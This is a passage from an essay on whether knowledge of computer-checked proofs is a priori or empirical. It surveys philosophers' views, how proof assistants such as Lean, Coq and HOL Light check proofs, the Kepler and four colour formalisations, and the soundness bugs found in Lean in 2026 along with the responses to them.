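W. V. Quine would not have found the table very useful. According to PhilPapers' *Apriority in mathematics*, he held that mathematical knowledge doesn't differ fundamentally from any other kind. In his 1951 paper *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, he argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group. When a prediction fails, we have to revise some belief, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. We could in principle revise mathematics or even logic, but we rarely do because we would then have to change so many other beliefs.

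Suppose Nora's program reports an exception and a colleague's program reports none. Nora could blame her program, her colleague's program or one of the machines, or she could decide that arithmetic is inconsistent. On Quine's view, she leaves arithmetic alone because changing it would be by far the most disruptive option, not because she knows it in some special way. All three beliefs listed above are, on this view, empirical in the same broad sense.

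BonJour's argument about conditionals also applies here. Nora can't decide what to revise unless she already sees that "one exception" and "no exceptions" conflict, and no experiment showed her that. Holism also doesn't answer the question people ask about computers, which is whether a printout supports a theorem as well as a proof that someone has read.

### Williamson: experience that trains a skill

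Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that some knowledge is a priori and some isn't, but thinks the difference is shallow. He compares it to the difference between red bicycles and other bicycles, which is real but unimportant. In *How Deep is the Distinction between A Priori and A Posteriori Knowledge?* he argues that experience often plays a role that is "more than purely enabling but less than strictly evidential".

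His example, which Boghossian quotes at length, is about a man named Norman, who has learned to recognise crimson things and red things by sight. When someone asks him whether all crimson things are red, Norman imagines something crimson, judges that it is red, and says yes. He is equally good at recognising recent volumes of *Who's Who*, a British directory of prominent people. When someone asks whether they are all red, he imagines one, judges that it is red, and says yes. Philosophers would call the first answer a priori knowledge and the second empirical, but Norman did almost the same thing both times. He used a skill that experience had trained, without recalling any particular book or crimson object.

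Williamson's *Is the A Priori/A Posteriori Distinction Superficial?* (2024) applies a later version of the argument to proofs. It describes a mathematician who writes down a long proof at night and checks it in the morning. She recognises a passage in her notebook as an instance of modus ponens, much as a chess grandmaster recognises a pattern on the board. She probably learned to do this through experience, by trial and error. If she does part of the checking in her head, she is using the same skill on imagined symbols. Williamson is happy for others to call the result a priori knowledge. Unlike Quine, he doesn't play down innate mental structure, and he thinks people's beliefs depend on both that structure and their experience.

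Reading code is an even better example of such a skill. Suppose Nora's first draft, in Python, goes through the numbers in `range(4, 1000000, 2)`. Python leaves out the endpoint, so the program would miss 1,000,000, which Nora needs for 1,000,003. An experienced programmer will probably stop at this line because similar lines have caused her trouble before. Those failures did more than teach her what the symbols mean, though they aren't premises in her reasoning about this line.

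Trust in a well-tested tool can look similar. Someone who has used the same calculator for ten years accepts its answers without thinking about its record, although she would have stopped long ago if it had often been wrong. If Williamson is right, Tymoczko and Burge both oversimplify her situation, Tymoczko by treating the calculator's record as a premise and Burge by treating its reliability as a mere enabling condition.

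The two cases differ, though, if the past experience turns out to be fake. The programmer can still work out that the loop stops too early, even after learning that all the faulty programs she trained on were invented exercises. But if the calculator's owner learns that somebody had secretly been replacing its answers with correct ones for ten years, she loses her reason to trust it. So experience seems close to an enabling condition for reading code and close to evidence for trusting the calculator, even if neither person was thinking about her past experience.

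### The defenders' reply

Boghossian doesn't believe that Norman knows anything about *Who's Who* in the way Williamson describes. Seeing a single red volume wouldn't justify a belief about all of them, so it is hard to see how imagining one could. Suppose Norman remembers that all the London taxis he saw were the same dark colour, but not whether it was navy blue, brown or black. He can't find out by imagining a taxi. If he does know what colour the books are, he must be recalling what they generally look like, and his knowledge then rests on past experience in the ordinary way. The same can be said of the calculator's owner, who may not recall any particular multiplication but does remember that the calculator works. Boghossian's reply therefore gives some support to Tymoczko.

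Boghossian holds that a reader of a proof either accepts a step on authority or sees for herself that it follows, and that her eyesight plays no third role in either case. This is convincing for a step of modus ponens, because once she has "A" and "if A, then B", she can get to "B" without looking at the next line. It is less convincing for a whole 200-page proof. Williamson points out that if someone told her she had been hallucinating half the time, she would no longer know whether the steps fitted together.

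Boghossian also observes that we could count every role that doesn't justify a belief as enabling, which would leave no role between enabling and justifying. But the dispute would then be about which roles justify.

Other philosophers are divided over Williamson's challenge. Jenkins and Kasaki (2015), in *The traditional conception of the a priori*, argue that there are several ways to resist it, and that Williamson is closer to Kant than he seems. *Experience and reasoning* develops the challenge and finds that two replies fail, one because it excludes clear cases of a priori knowledge and the other because it counts clear cases of empirical knowledge as a priori.

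### Disagreements that survive a fixed definition

Kitcher and Burge can agree about everything that happens to Nora. Both would tell her to stop relying on the lemma if she heard about a faulty chip. They disagree about whether the mere possibility of such news makes her knowledge empirical, but this is largely a disagreement about how to define "a priori".

On BonJour's or Kitcher's definition, Nora's knowledge is empirical whether or not the reliability premise is part of her warrant. On the definition used here, which considers only where the warrant comes from, the answer depends largely on whether the premise is part of it. Tymoczko and Burge could both accept this definition and still disagree about the premise, and therefore about Nora.

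Their disagreement is about justification in general. BonJour imagined another Norman, a clairvoyant whose beliefs about the President's whereabouts are reliably true, though he has no reason to think he is clairvoyant. Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, who doesn't know that a device in his head gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. Boghossian thinks that neither man's beliefs are justified. Reliabilists have to say that both men's beliefs are justified, because they hold that a reliable method is enough whether or not the person knows it is reliable. Someone who sides with Boghossian will probably want Nora to have some reason to think that her computer works, and it is hard to see how that reason could be anything but empirical. Burge doesn't require such a reason, but he is not a simple reliabilist, since he wouldn't extend his a priori entitlement to a device like Truetemp's.

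People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a program's run counts as reasoning, and whether tests of a program are evidence for its results or only a way to improve it. Dropping the distinction between a priori and empirical knowledge doesn't help with these questions. Someone who follows Williamson and stops caring whether Nora's knowledge is a priori still has to decide whether she should believe the output of an untested program.

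## How a proof assistant checks a proof

People who accepted the four colour theorem in 1976 had to trust programs that Appel and Koch had written for that one problem. A proof assistant checks every theorem with the same program, using the same few rules. We can see how this works by following a very small theorem through Lean: if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true.

### A small theorem in Lean

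Someone could type the theorem and its proof like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem `swap` and states it. `Prop` means that A and B can be any propositions, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The lines after `by` are instructions, called *tactics* in Lean, for building a proof. `intro h` assumes A ∧ B and calls the assumption `h`. `constructor` splits the goal, B ∧ A, into its two halves, and the last two lines each prove one half using `h`.

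These instructions aren't yet the proof. Lean runs them and builds a *proof term*:

```
fun A B h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

Lean treats a proposition as a type and its proofs as objects of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "natural number". A proof of A ∧ B is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of A → B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that applying such a function to a proof of A is the same move as modus ponens. The term above is a function that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order.

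The kernel now works out what this term proves:

1. Let A and B be any propositions, and let `h` be any proof of A ∧ B.
2. `h.right` is the second half of the pair, so it proves B.
3. `h.left` is the first half, so it proves A.
4. `And.intro` makes a pair from a proof of B and a proof of A, and this pair proves B ∧ A.
5. The whole term turns any proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A, so it proves A ∧ B → B ∧ A.

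Finally, the kernel compares this result with the statement in the first line. They match, so it accepts the theorem. If the term had the two halves the wrong way round, it would prove A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the comparison would fail. (Other parts of Lean would normally report the mistake before the kernel received the term.)

The command `#print axioms swap` then lists the axioms that the proof depends on. For `swap` there are none, because the rules for pairs and functions are enough. Most theorems in Mathlib depend on some or all of these three:

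- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when we group objects by some relation, related objects count as equal in the new collection, as 1 and 13 do on a clock face.
- `Classical.choice`: if there is at least one object of some type, we may pick one, even without a rule for finding it.

For example, Lean's proof that every proposition is either true or false uses all three. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished, and the list of axioms for any theorem that relies on the gap then includes an extra one, `sorryAx`.

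### Why the kernel is small

Tactics can be far more complicated than the ones in `swap`. Some search through thousands of possible steps, and an AI system can write the whole script. But according to the Lean reference manual, each tactic must produce a term that the kernel checks, so faults in tactics don't threaten the soundness of the system. The same goes for any software used to look for a proof. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) describes Python programs that search for unusual algebraic structures. A mistake in them could cause the search to miss a structure or produce a file that Lean rejects, but it couldn't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

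The check's reliability therefore depends almost entirely on the kernel, and a short program is easier to get right than a long one. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, which is a lot to read closely but far less than Mathlib's two million lines. Older systems didn't always have this advantage. In the 1990s the computer scientist J Moore remarked that the prover NQTHM had been longer than all its proofs until one particularly long proof, so before then anyone who wanted to believe its results would have done better to read the proofs than the program.

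A proof term is also an object that people can store and share, so nobody has to rely on one kernel. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small independent program can check. A sceptic can then write her own checker and run it on the same proof. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro 2024) presents such a checker for Lean, which can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Using a separate checker is better than running the official kernel twice, because a second run would repeat any mistake in the kernel's code.

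Kernels can also calculate. Nora could write her search for pairs of primes inside Lean, prove that the lemma is true if the search succeeds, and have the kernel run the search. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) does this for a similar problem. A number is *powerful* if the square of each of its prime factors divides it, as with 72 = 2³ × 3². The conjecture is that three consecutive numbers are never all powerful. If the first of three consecutive powerful numbers were even, the third would be too, and one of them would be divisible by 2 but not by 4, so it wouldn't be powerful. The first number must therefore be odd. The kernel's calculation leaves only seven candidates for it below 10^14, and in each case the middle number isn't powerful. The smallest candidate is 25, which gives 25, 26 and 27, and 26 is 2 × 13.

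Lean's `native_decide` tactic does such calculations much faster. It compiles the search into machine code and accepts the answer. The paper forbids it, because anyone who relied on the result would have to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel. Kernels are slow at arithmetic, so people who formalise large calculations repeatedly have to choose between running them faster and trusting less code.

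### Pollack's two questions

Suppose someone hands over some computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asked how this could give anyone a reason to believe the theorem. The example was imaginary then, but such a proof now exists.

Pollack split the problem into two questions. The first is whether the files contain a correct derivation in a particular formal system. A machine can check this, but we need some reason to believe the machine. The second is whether the derived formula means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can check this, because what people mean by the theorem is not formal.

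For the first question, Pollack recommended reading a simple checker instead of the proof. A person who understands the rules of the logic, and why the checker accepts only derivations that follow them, has a reason to believe any derivation it accepts. He thought belief in mathematics has to come from somebody's own experience of understanding, and she meets this requirement by understanding the method of checking instead of the proof. She can also recheck the proof with other programs, and if different people do this, confidence in the proof can grow gradually, as it does with an ordinary proof. Pollack used this to answer De Millo and his co-authors, who had said that people must believe a formal verification blindly or not at all.

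To answer the second question, a person needs to read only the statement, the definitions it uses (and the definitions those use), and any assumptions. She can skip the lemmas because the checker has verified them. For `swap`, the first line is enough. A theorem about more complicated objects may depend on hundreds of lines of definitions, and people can make mistakes in them even if the proof is correct.

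Pollack also suggested how to deal with proofs like Appel and Haken's. One could prove formally that a program tests configurations correctly, prove that the theorem follows if they all pass, and then run the program inside the proof assistant. Gonthier took roughly this approach a few years later.

### The four colour theorem in Coq

In 2000, the computer scientist Gonthier set out only to see whether Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, could handle part of the code from the 1997 proof. He didn't think that running such code repeatedly was good evidence for its results, since this can't reveal a programmer's mistake. So he proved that the code met a specification. He then concluded that the only way to settle whether the specification was right was to formalise the entire proof. He dates the completion of this formalisation to 2005, though other accounts give 2004.

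Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* describes a proof of about 60,000 lines. Anyone who wants to know what it proves has to read about 230 of them, 200 that define the real numbers and 30 that define maps, regions and borders.

The reducibility part relies on Coq's ability to calculate. In Coq's logic, a statement about 2 + 2 and the same statement about 4 are identical, so a proof of one is a proof of the other. Gonthier quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that 2 + 2 = 4 is checked rather than proved. Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, and proved that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. The proof for any particular configuration then applies this result and observes that "true" equals "true". For the second step, Coq has to run the program to see that it returns "true". For one configuration with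 a ring of fourteen countries, this replaces a written argument of 20 million cases, and it took Coq an hour. The whole proof took three days to check. The 1997 programs had needed about three hours, on computers ten years older.

The proof term stays a manageable size because it doesn't record these calculations. Someone who read the entire term would find an instruction to calculate and a proof that the calculation establishes the result, but not the 20 million cases. In that respect, the proof of the four colour theorem is no more surveyable in Coq than it was in 1976.

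### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler wrote that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls fill π/√18 of the space, about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined a long text with computer calculations, whose code and data came to about three gigabytes.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that they "became exhausted and quit". The full proof didn't appear in print until 2006. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that would bypass the referees.

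Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, state the theorem for balls of radius 1. For every arrangement there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

centres of balls. The large sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so if we divide by r³ we get (apart from balls that stick out at the edge) the share of the sphere that the balls fill. This share is at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks to nothing as r grows.

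The proof supposes that some arrangement does better, and shows that a small cluster of balls in it would then have to follow one of a finite list of patterns. The final version of the list has 18,762 entries. Flyspeck had to verify about 300 pages of text and the results of three kinds of calculation:

| Part of the proof | What it involves | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The main argument, given the results of the calculations | About 5 hours |
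| List of patterns | A search that goes through about 2 billion graphs | Less than a day |
| Linear programs | 43,078 systems of inequalities that have no solution | Less than a day |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Nearly 1,000, cut into more than 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

The nonlinear inequalities were the hardest because each one covers infinitely many numbers. A simple example is the claim that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. In this range x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least −0.108, which doesn't prove the claim. But if we cut the range in half, the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 for x from 1 to 1.5, and at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392 for x from 1.5 to 2, so the claim is true. Flyspeck used refined versions of this method on inequalities with up to six variables.

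The team did most of the work in HOL Light, whose kernel has only ten rules of inference, three axioms and a few hundred lines of code. HOL Light relies on the language it runs in to let only the kernel create theorems, and it doesn't normally keep proof terms. For the inequalities, HOL Light had to derive the result of every addition and multiplication from its rules instead of using the processor's own arithmetic. Hales had got an ordinary program for these inequalities down to about 10 hours, and the formal check took roughly 500 times as long.

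The Flyspeck team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014, after an estimated 20 years of combined work by its members and about half a million lines of code. Researchers at Radboud University then reran the inequalities on their own machines, which took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results. The main part of the proof also passed a check in HOL Zero, a separate program. Even so, the journal took two years to accept the official account, which it published in 2017.

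The formal proof differs from the one the referees read, because Hales had reorganised the argument and the team corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The most serious error was in the original proof of a result called the main estimate. The referees had been 99% certain of a proof that contained a mistake, although Hales and his colleagues repaired it and the theorem is true. The team also found a fault in the program that had produced the list of patterns. The fault made no difference in 1998, but it later left two patterns out of a draft of the new proof.

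Trusting Flyspeck requires trusting more than a few hundred lines of code. The team checked the list of patterns in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, which ran the search as compiled code in a few hours. Later experiments suggested that HOL Light would need about 3,000 hours. The HOL Light proof therefore assumes that the list is complete, and Hales translated the statement of that assumption by hand. He calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

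### What remains of Tymoczko's argument

Gonthier's proof largely removes the need to trust the program and data behind the four colour theorem, though we still have to trust the machine. Nobody has to trust his reducibility test, because he proved that it works. A mistyped configuration could have made part of the proof fail, but it couldn't have produced a false theorem, because Coq checks that the list he used is unavoidable and that everything on it is reducible. This is progress because Tymoczko's worry was most serious for code that a few people write for a single purpose and hardly anyone else uses.

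People have to trust the checker instead, and a person can survey a checker even when nobody can survey the proof. A checker would also help the Martians in the story of Simon. Suppose they accepted his results only if he wrote out every step for a clerk who knew only ten rules. They still wouldn't know how he finds his proofs, but that would no longer matter much.

But very few of the people who accept the four colour theorem have read Coq's kernel. Gonthier argues that they can trust it because none of the software he relied on is specific to the four colour theorem, and people constantly test all of it on other jobs. He says that the validity of a checker "can be ascertained empirically because it does run on many inputs". This is a good argument, and Appel and Koch couldn't have made it about their programs, but it appeals to a track record. Formal checking has made the theorem much more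 certain for someone who relies on this argument, but her knowledge of the theorem is no less empirical.

A person who does read the kernel, and sees why it can accept only correct derivations, has an a priori warrant for a conditional claim: if the kernel, run according to its code, accepts this proof, then the theorem follows from the axioms. She still has to believe that the machine ran the code properly. Pollack conceded this, and admitted that his approach was therefore "not entirely successful philosophically". Our confidence in a processor depends on physics and on experiments, and we can't remove this dependence by verifying the processor's design, because the design is only a model of the physical object. (The verification would also be a long formal proof that something has to check.)

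Pollack thought that a person who reads an ordinary proof doesn't depend on empirical knowledge in this way, although she relies on her brain. One of his reasons was that nobody has an empirical theory of how people think. This is a strange reason, because a successful theory of the brain would hardly make everybody's mathematical knowledge empirical. Hume's regress gives a better reason, because it starts when we demand evidence for our own reasoning, not when we demand it for a processor. Burge would still deny that a person needs evidence about the processor, and a kernel suits his view particularly well because a person could take each step it takes.

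People can read some formal proofs. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), a post on the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson's blog, mentions two languages designed with human readers in mind, Mizar and Isar. A mathematician who follows such a proof can know the theorem without relying on the checker. Readability helps much less with calculations. In an email discussion between Makarius, Paulson and colleagues (2016), Mark Adams, who had audited Flyspeck, pointed out that readable scripts don't really help where the steps are highly automated, as they are for Flyspeck's inequalities.

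Formal checking also changes Tymoczko's example of a supercomputer that reports a contradiction in arithmetic. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, recall that the mathematician Edward Nelson announced such a contradiction in 2011 and withdrew it when others pointed out a subtle flaw. They could find the flaw because Nelson had given an argument they could follow, which Tymoczko's supercomputer does not. If the supercomputer produced a formal proof, people still couldn't follow it, but they could run it through several independent checkers. If all of these accepted it, an error by the supercomputer would be a much less plausible explanation. Most mathematicians would probably then suspect a fault that the checkers shared, and they could look for one by reading a few thousand lines of code.

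People have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because formal checking does not cover this at all. Someone who reads Gonthier's 230 lines and satisfies herself that they define maps and colours correctly is doing ordinary mathematics, and her warrant for that part is a priori. If she takes someone else's word for it, she is relying on testimony, and running more proof checkers can't show whether that person read the definitions carefully.

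## Errors in proof checkers and proofs that a checker is correct

Gonthier trusted Coq partly because people constantly run it on other proofs, so a fault would probably have come to light. Lean had a similar record until 2026. According to Breitner, who helps develop it, people had found very few *soundness bugs*, faults that let a checker accept a proof of something false. In the summer of 2026 they found several within a few weeks, mostly with the help of AI systems. Even one soundness bug is serious, because anyone who can prove a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, can then prove any statement.

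### A disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Lean also reported that the proof used no axioms (Brossard 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*), so the axiom list gave no warning either.

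Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a fault in the kernel and reported it as issue 14576. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the fault in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean users can define a type of object partly in terms of itself; for example, a tree might consist of a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a definition in a simpler form and checks that form. Any expression that made no difference to the simpler form dropped out during the rewriting, so the kernel never checked it. Someone who put a nonsensical expression there could derive a contradiction. De Moura describes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. His team had a repair ready an hour after the report.

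The fault had probably been in Lean 4 for almost three years, though the post-mortem doesn't give its age. Brossard lists every version up to 4.31.0 as affected, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a public register of software faults, lists every version before the repaired one. The first stable version came out in September 2023.

Probably no genuine theorem depended on the fault. The post-mortem mentions none, and according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the repaired kernel, which would reject any proof that needed the fault, still accepts all of Mathlib. This doesn't cover every project outside Mathlib, but a mathematician is very unlikely to have triggered the fault by accident, because in ordinary use another part of Lean catches the bad expression before the kernel receives the definition. Kumar's proof had to bypass that part.

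Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version that accepted Kumar's proof was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which made it wrongly accept that expression. Nanoda had already been fixed by the time anyone reported the fault in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in a screenshot

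On 9 September 2026, five days after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published a “proof” of the theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the company had found a fault in Lean while using an AI model to review code.

Lean can evaluate an expression either by applying the definitions step by step or by compiling a program and running it. The two methods should always agree, but they disagreed for a function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, the definitions gave an empty string, while the compiled program returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its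 negation.

The fault was outside the kernel. The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts a compiled program's answer without checking it. Lean's list of axioms for the theorem included one from `native_decide` alongside the three usual ones, so anyone who read it could see that the proof relied on the compiler as well as the kernel. Lean's developers repaired most of the fault within about three hours and the rest within five days.

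Banning the tactic outright would throw out many harmless proofs. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a post on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) observes that AI systems often use the tactic and that most of these uses are benign. GasStationManager suggests counting such a step as verified only once a person or an AI system has found another proof of the same claim without the tactic.

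### More checkers

The usual advice for a proof from an untrusted source is to export it from Lean and check it in a separate process. This stops some soundness bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found it in July with the help of an AI model. Exporting the proof did not stop bug 14576, so people needed a second checker without the same fault.

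Many Lean checkers are now available. The Lean Kernel Arena runs them on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. It had 5 checkers in February 2026, according to Breitner's post in the Lean forum's Zulip Chat Archive, and 36 by December. One of its test files contains the fault behind the Collatz proof. The Arena's results for *Test "nested-unused-param"* show that an old version of the official kernel accepts the file, while the current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

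The 36 checkers are not all independent. Several are versions of the official kernel, and names like "still-nanoda" and "sokonanoda" suggest that others descend from nanoda. Lean4lean comes directly from the official kernel. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean probably has some of the same bugs, and in July it did have bug 14576.

Independently written checkers can also share an error. In August Lean's developers repaired a test for whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel couldn't determine what sort of thing the expression was, the test returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression as meaningless. This allowed a proof of a contradiction, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted that proof too. The same notes describe a second copy of the faulty test elsewhere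 in the official kernel, which needed its own repair.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026), he compares storing whole proofs so that a second program can check them to towing a spare car everywhere. When Lean failed in July, the independent checker failed too. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a kernel. Two days after he wrote this, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for mistakes, and the independent checker nanoda caught all the additional mistakes the system had found by then. Because these came from a deliberate search, Paulson could still say that he had never heard of an independent checker exposing a false theorem that someone already believed.

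Paulson's remedy is to put less in the kernel. In HOL Light and Isabelle, developers use a few simple principles to construct types such as the tree made of smaller trees, and prove that these types behave as they should, so mistakes in the construction can't lead to contradictions. Lean's kernel instead contains rules for such types, and a mistake in applying them caused bug 14576. Paulson admits that the construction is tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but he is surely right that programmers have fewer places to make mistakes in a kernel that does less.

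### Two checkers with a shared flaw

The bug led some people to conclude that a Lean check means very little. Xena reports this reaction and the opposite one, that a theorem with Lean code must be correct because that is how Lean works, and describes the truth as more subtle. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a second checker can help.

Suppose that a checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a given false proof. If a second checker is just as reliable and fails independently of the first, the chance that both accept the proof is

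1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that the checkers share a flaw that makes both accept it. The chance that both accept it is then

1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 10,000. The second checker still makes the pair ten times as reliable as one checker, but without the shared flaw it would have made the pair a thousand times as reliable. A third checker with the same shared flaw would hardly help, as it would lower the chance only from 0.000101 to 0.000100. It would be much more useful to find a checker that works differently, even if that checker makes more mistakes of its own.

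The chance that an accepted theorem is false also depends on what fraction of submitted proofs are false. If one submitted proof in ten is false, and both checkers accept all the correct ones, about 1 in 90,000 accepted proofs will be false.

The calculation also treats the false proof as a random pick, which is reasonable for honest mistakes. Kumar's proof was different because it combined two unrelated faults. If someone can search for a false proof that both checkers accept, the checkers' separate failure rates matter much less than whether each has a fault the search can find. De Moura is right that the July proof needed two distinct bugs, but that is less reassuring if one search can find both.

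### A checker with a proof

More testing can find further faults in a checker but can't show that none remain, which a proof that the checker is correct could do. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now came with con-leche, the first checker for Lean that is written in Lean and has a complete consistency proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

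The proof translates Lean's types into sets. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Every type corresponds to a set, and every object of that type corresponds to a member of the set.
2. A true proposition corresponds to a set with one member, and a false proposition to the empty set.
3. Whenever con-leche accepts an object as belonging to a type, the corresponding set-theoretic object really is a member of the corresponding set.
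4. A proof of 0 = 1 would have to correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche never accepts a proof of 0 = 1.

Step 3 takes nearly all of the work because it must cover every rule the program applies. The step would have failed for a checker with bug 14576, because such a checker accepts a definition without establishing that all its parts make sense.

It matters that con-leche accepts all of Mathlib, because a checker that rejected every proof would also be consistent. De Moura reports that con-leche checks the library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

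Breitner first asked Claude, in July, for a checker that would justify each step in set theory while it ran. Such a checker needs no general proof of correctness, because it produces a separate justification for every theorem it accepts. It came to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow. Con-leche's proof applies to all its runs in advance, so the program doesn't have to produce a new justification each time.

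Carneiro's lean4lean, a longer-running attempt to prove a checker correct, shows why a partial proof is not enough. When bug 14576 was found, the consistency proof didn't yet cover the self-referring definitions involved, and lean4lean had the bug. De Moura says that finishing that part of the proof would have exposed it. In early December Breitner had heard that AI systems had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

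Nobody needs to take Claude's word for con-leche's proof, because Lean's official kernel has checked it. Faults in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche, which makes the check look circular, but a kernel with an undiscovered fault can still give the correct result for nearly every proof. The check could have failed only if the proof contained a mistake that one of the kernel's remaining faults let through. That seems unlikely to happen by accident, given how carefully people had to construct the false proofs of that summer. Other checkers can check the proof too.

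### What set theory has to supply

Con-leche's proof assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. The proof cannot avoid this assumption, because Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that no consistent formal system with a mechanically checkable list of rules and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Call such a system S. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G in the language of arithmetic that is true exactly when S doesn't prove G. The rest of the argument is short:

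1. Suppose that S proves G. S is strong enough to confirm any particular proof in S, so S also proves that it proves G. But this contradicts G, so S is inconsistent.
2. Therefore, if S is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means that G is true.
3. S contains enough arithmetic to carry out this reasoning itself. So S proves "if S is consistent, then G".
4. If S also proved "S is consistent", it would prove G, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

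A system's proof of its own consistency is poor evidence that it is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

Lean's logic therefore can't prove its own consistency without further assumptions. The official kernel checked a conditional claim, that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. The set theory has to be fairly strong. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a type theory of Lean's kind, and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The translation back requires a series of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that the usual axioms, if consistent, can't prove that they exist.

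John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, ran into the same limit in 2006 when he used it to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. He showed that HOL Light can prove the consistency of its logic without the axiom that there are infinitely many objects. With an added axiom that provides a much larger infinite collection, it can prove the consistency of its normal logic. In both cases the system doing the proving is stronger than the one it proves consistent. Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing new definitions. Kumar and other researchers later went further with Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Paulson calls "the ultimate" choice for anyone mainly concerned with soundness.

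It isn't obvious whether the warrant for believing that set theory is consistent is a priori or empirical. Some think that we can see it is consistent by understanding what sets are, which would make the warrant a priori. Others point out that mathematicians have used the theory for more than a century without finding a contradiction, which would make the warrant empirical. But proofs on paper also rely on set theory, although they rarely need inaccessible cardinals. So the consistency assumption does little to show that relying on a checker is more empirical than relying on a colleague.

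### The program and its run

A proof about con-leche is a proof about an algorithm. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that such proofs can never guarantee what a computer will do. We can prove that a program produces a certain result on an abstract machine because we define how that machine behaves. A physical computer is a causal system, and we can learn only from experience whether it behaves like the abstract one. Fetzer's article angered many people who worked on verification, but Pollack later conceded much the same on this point.

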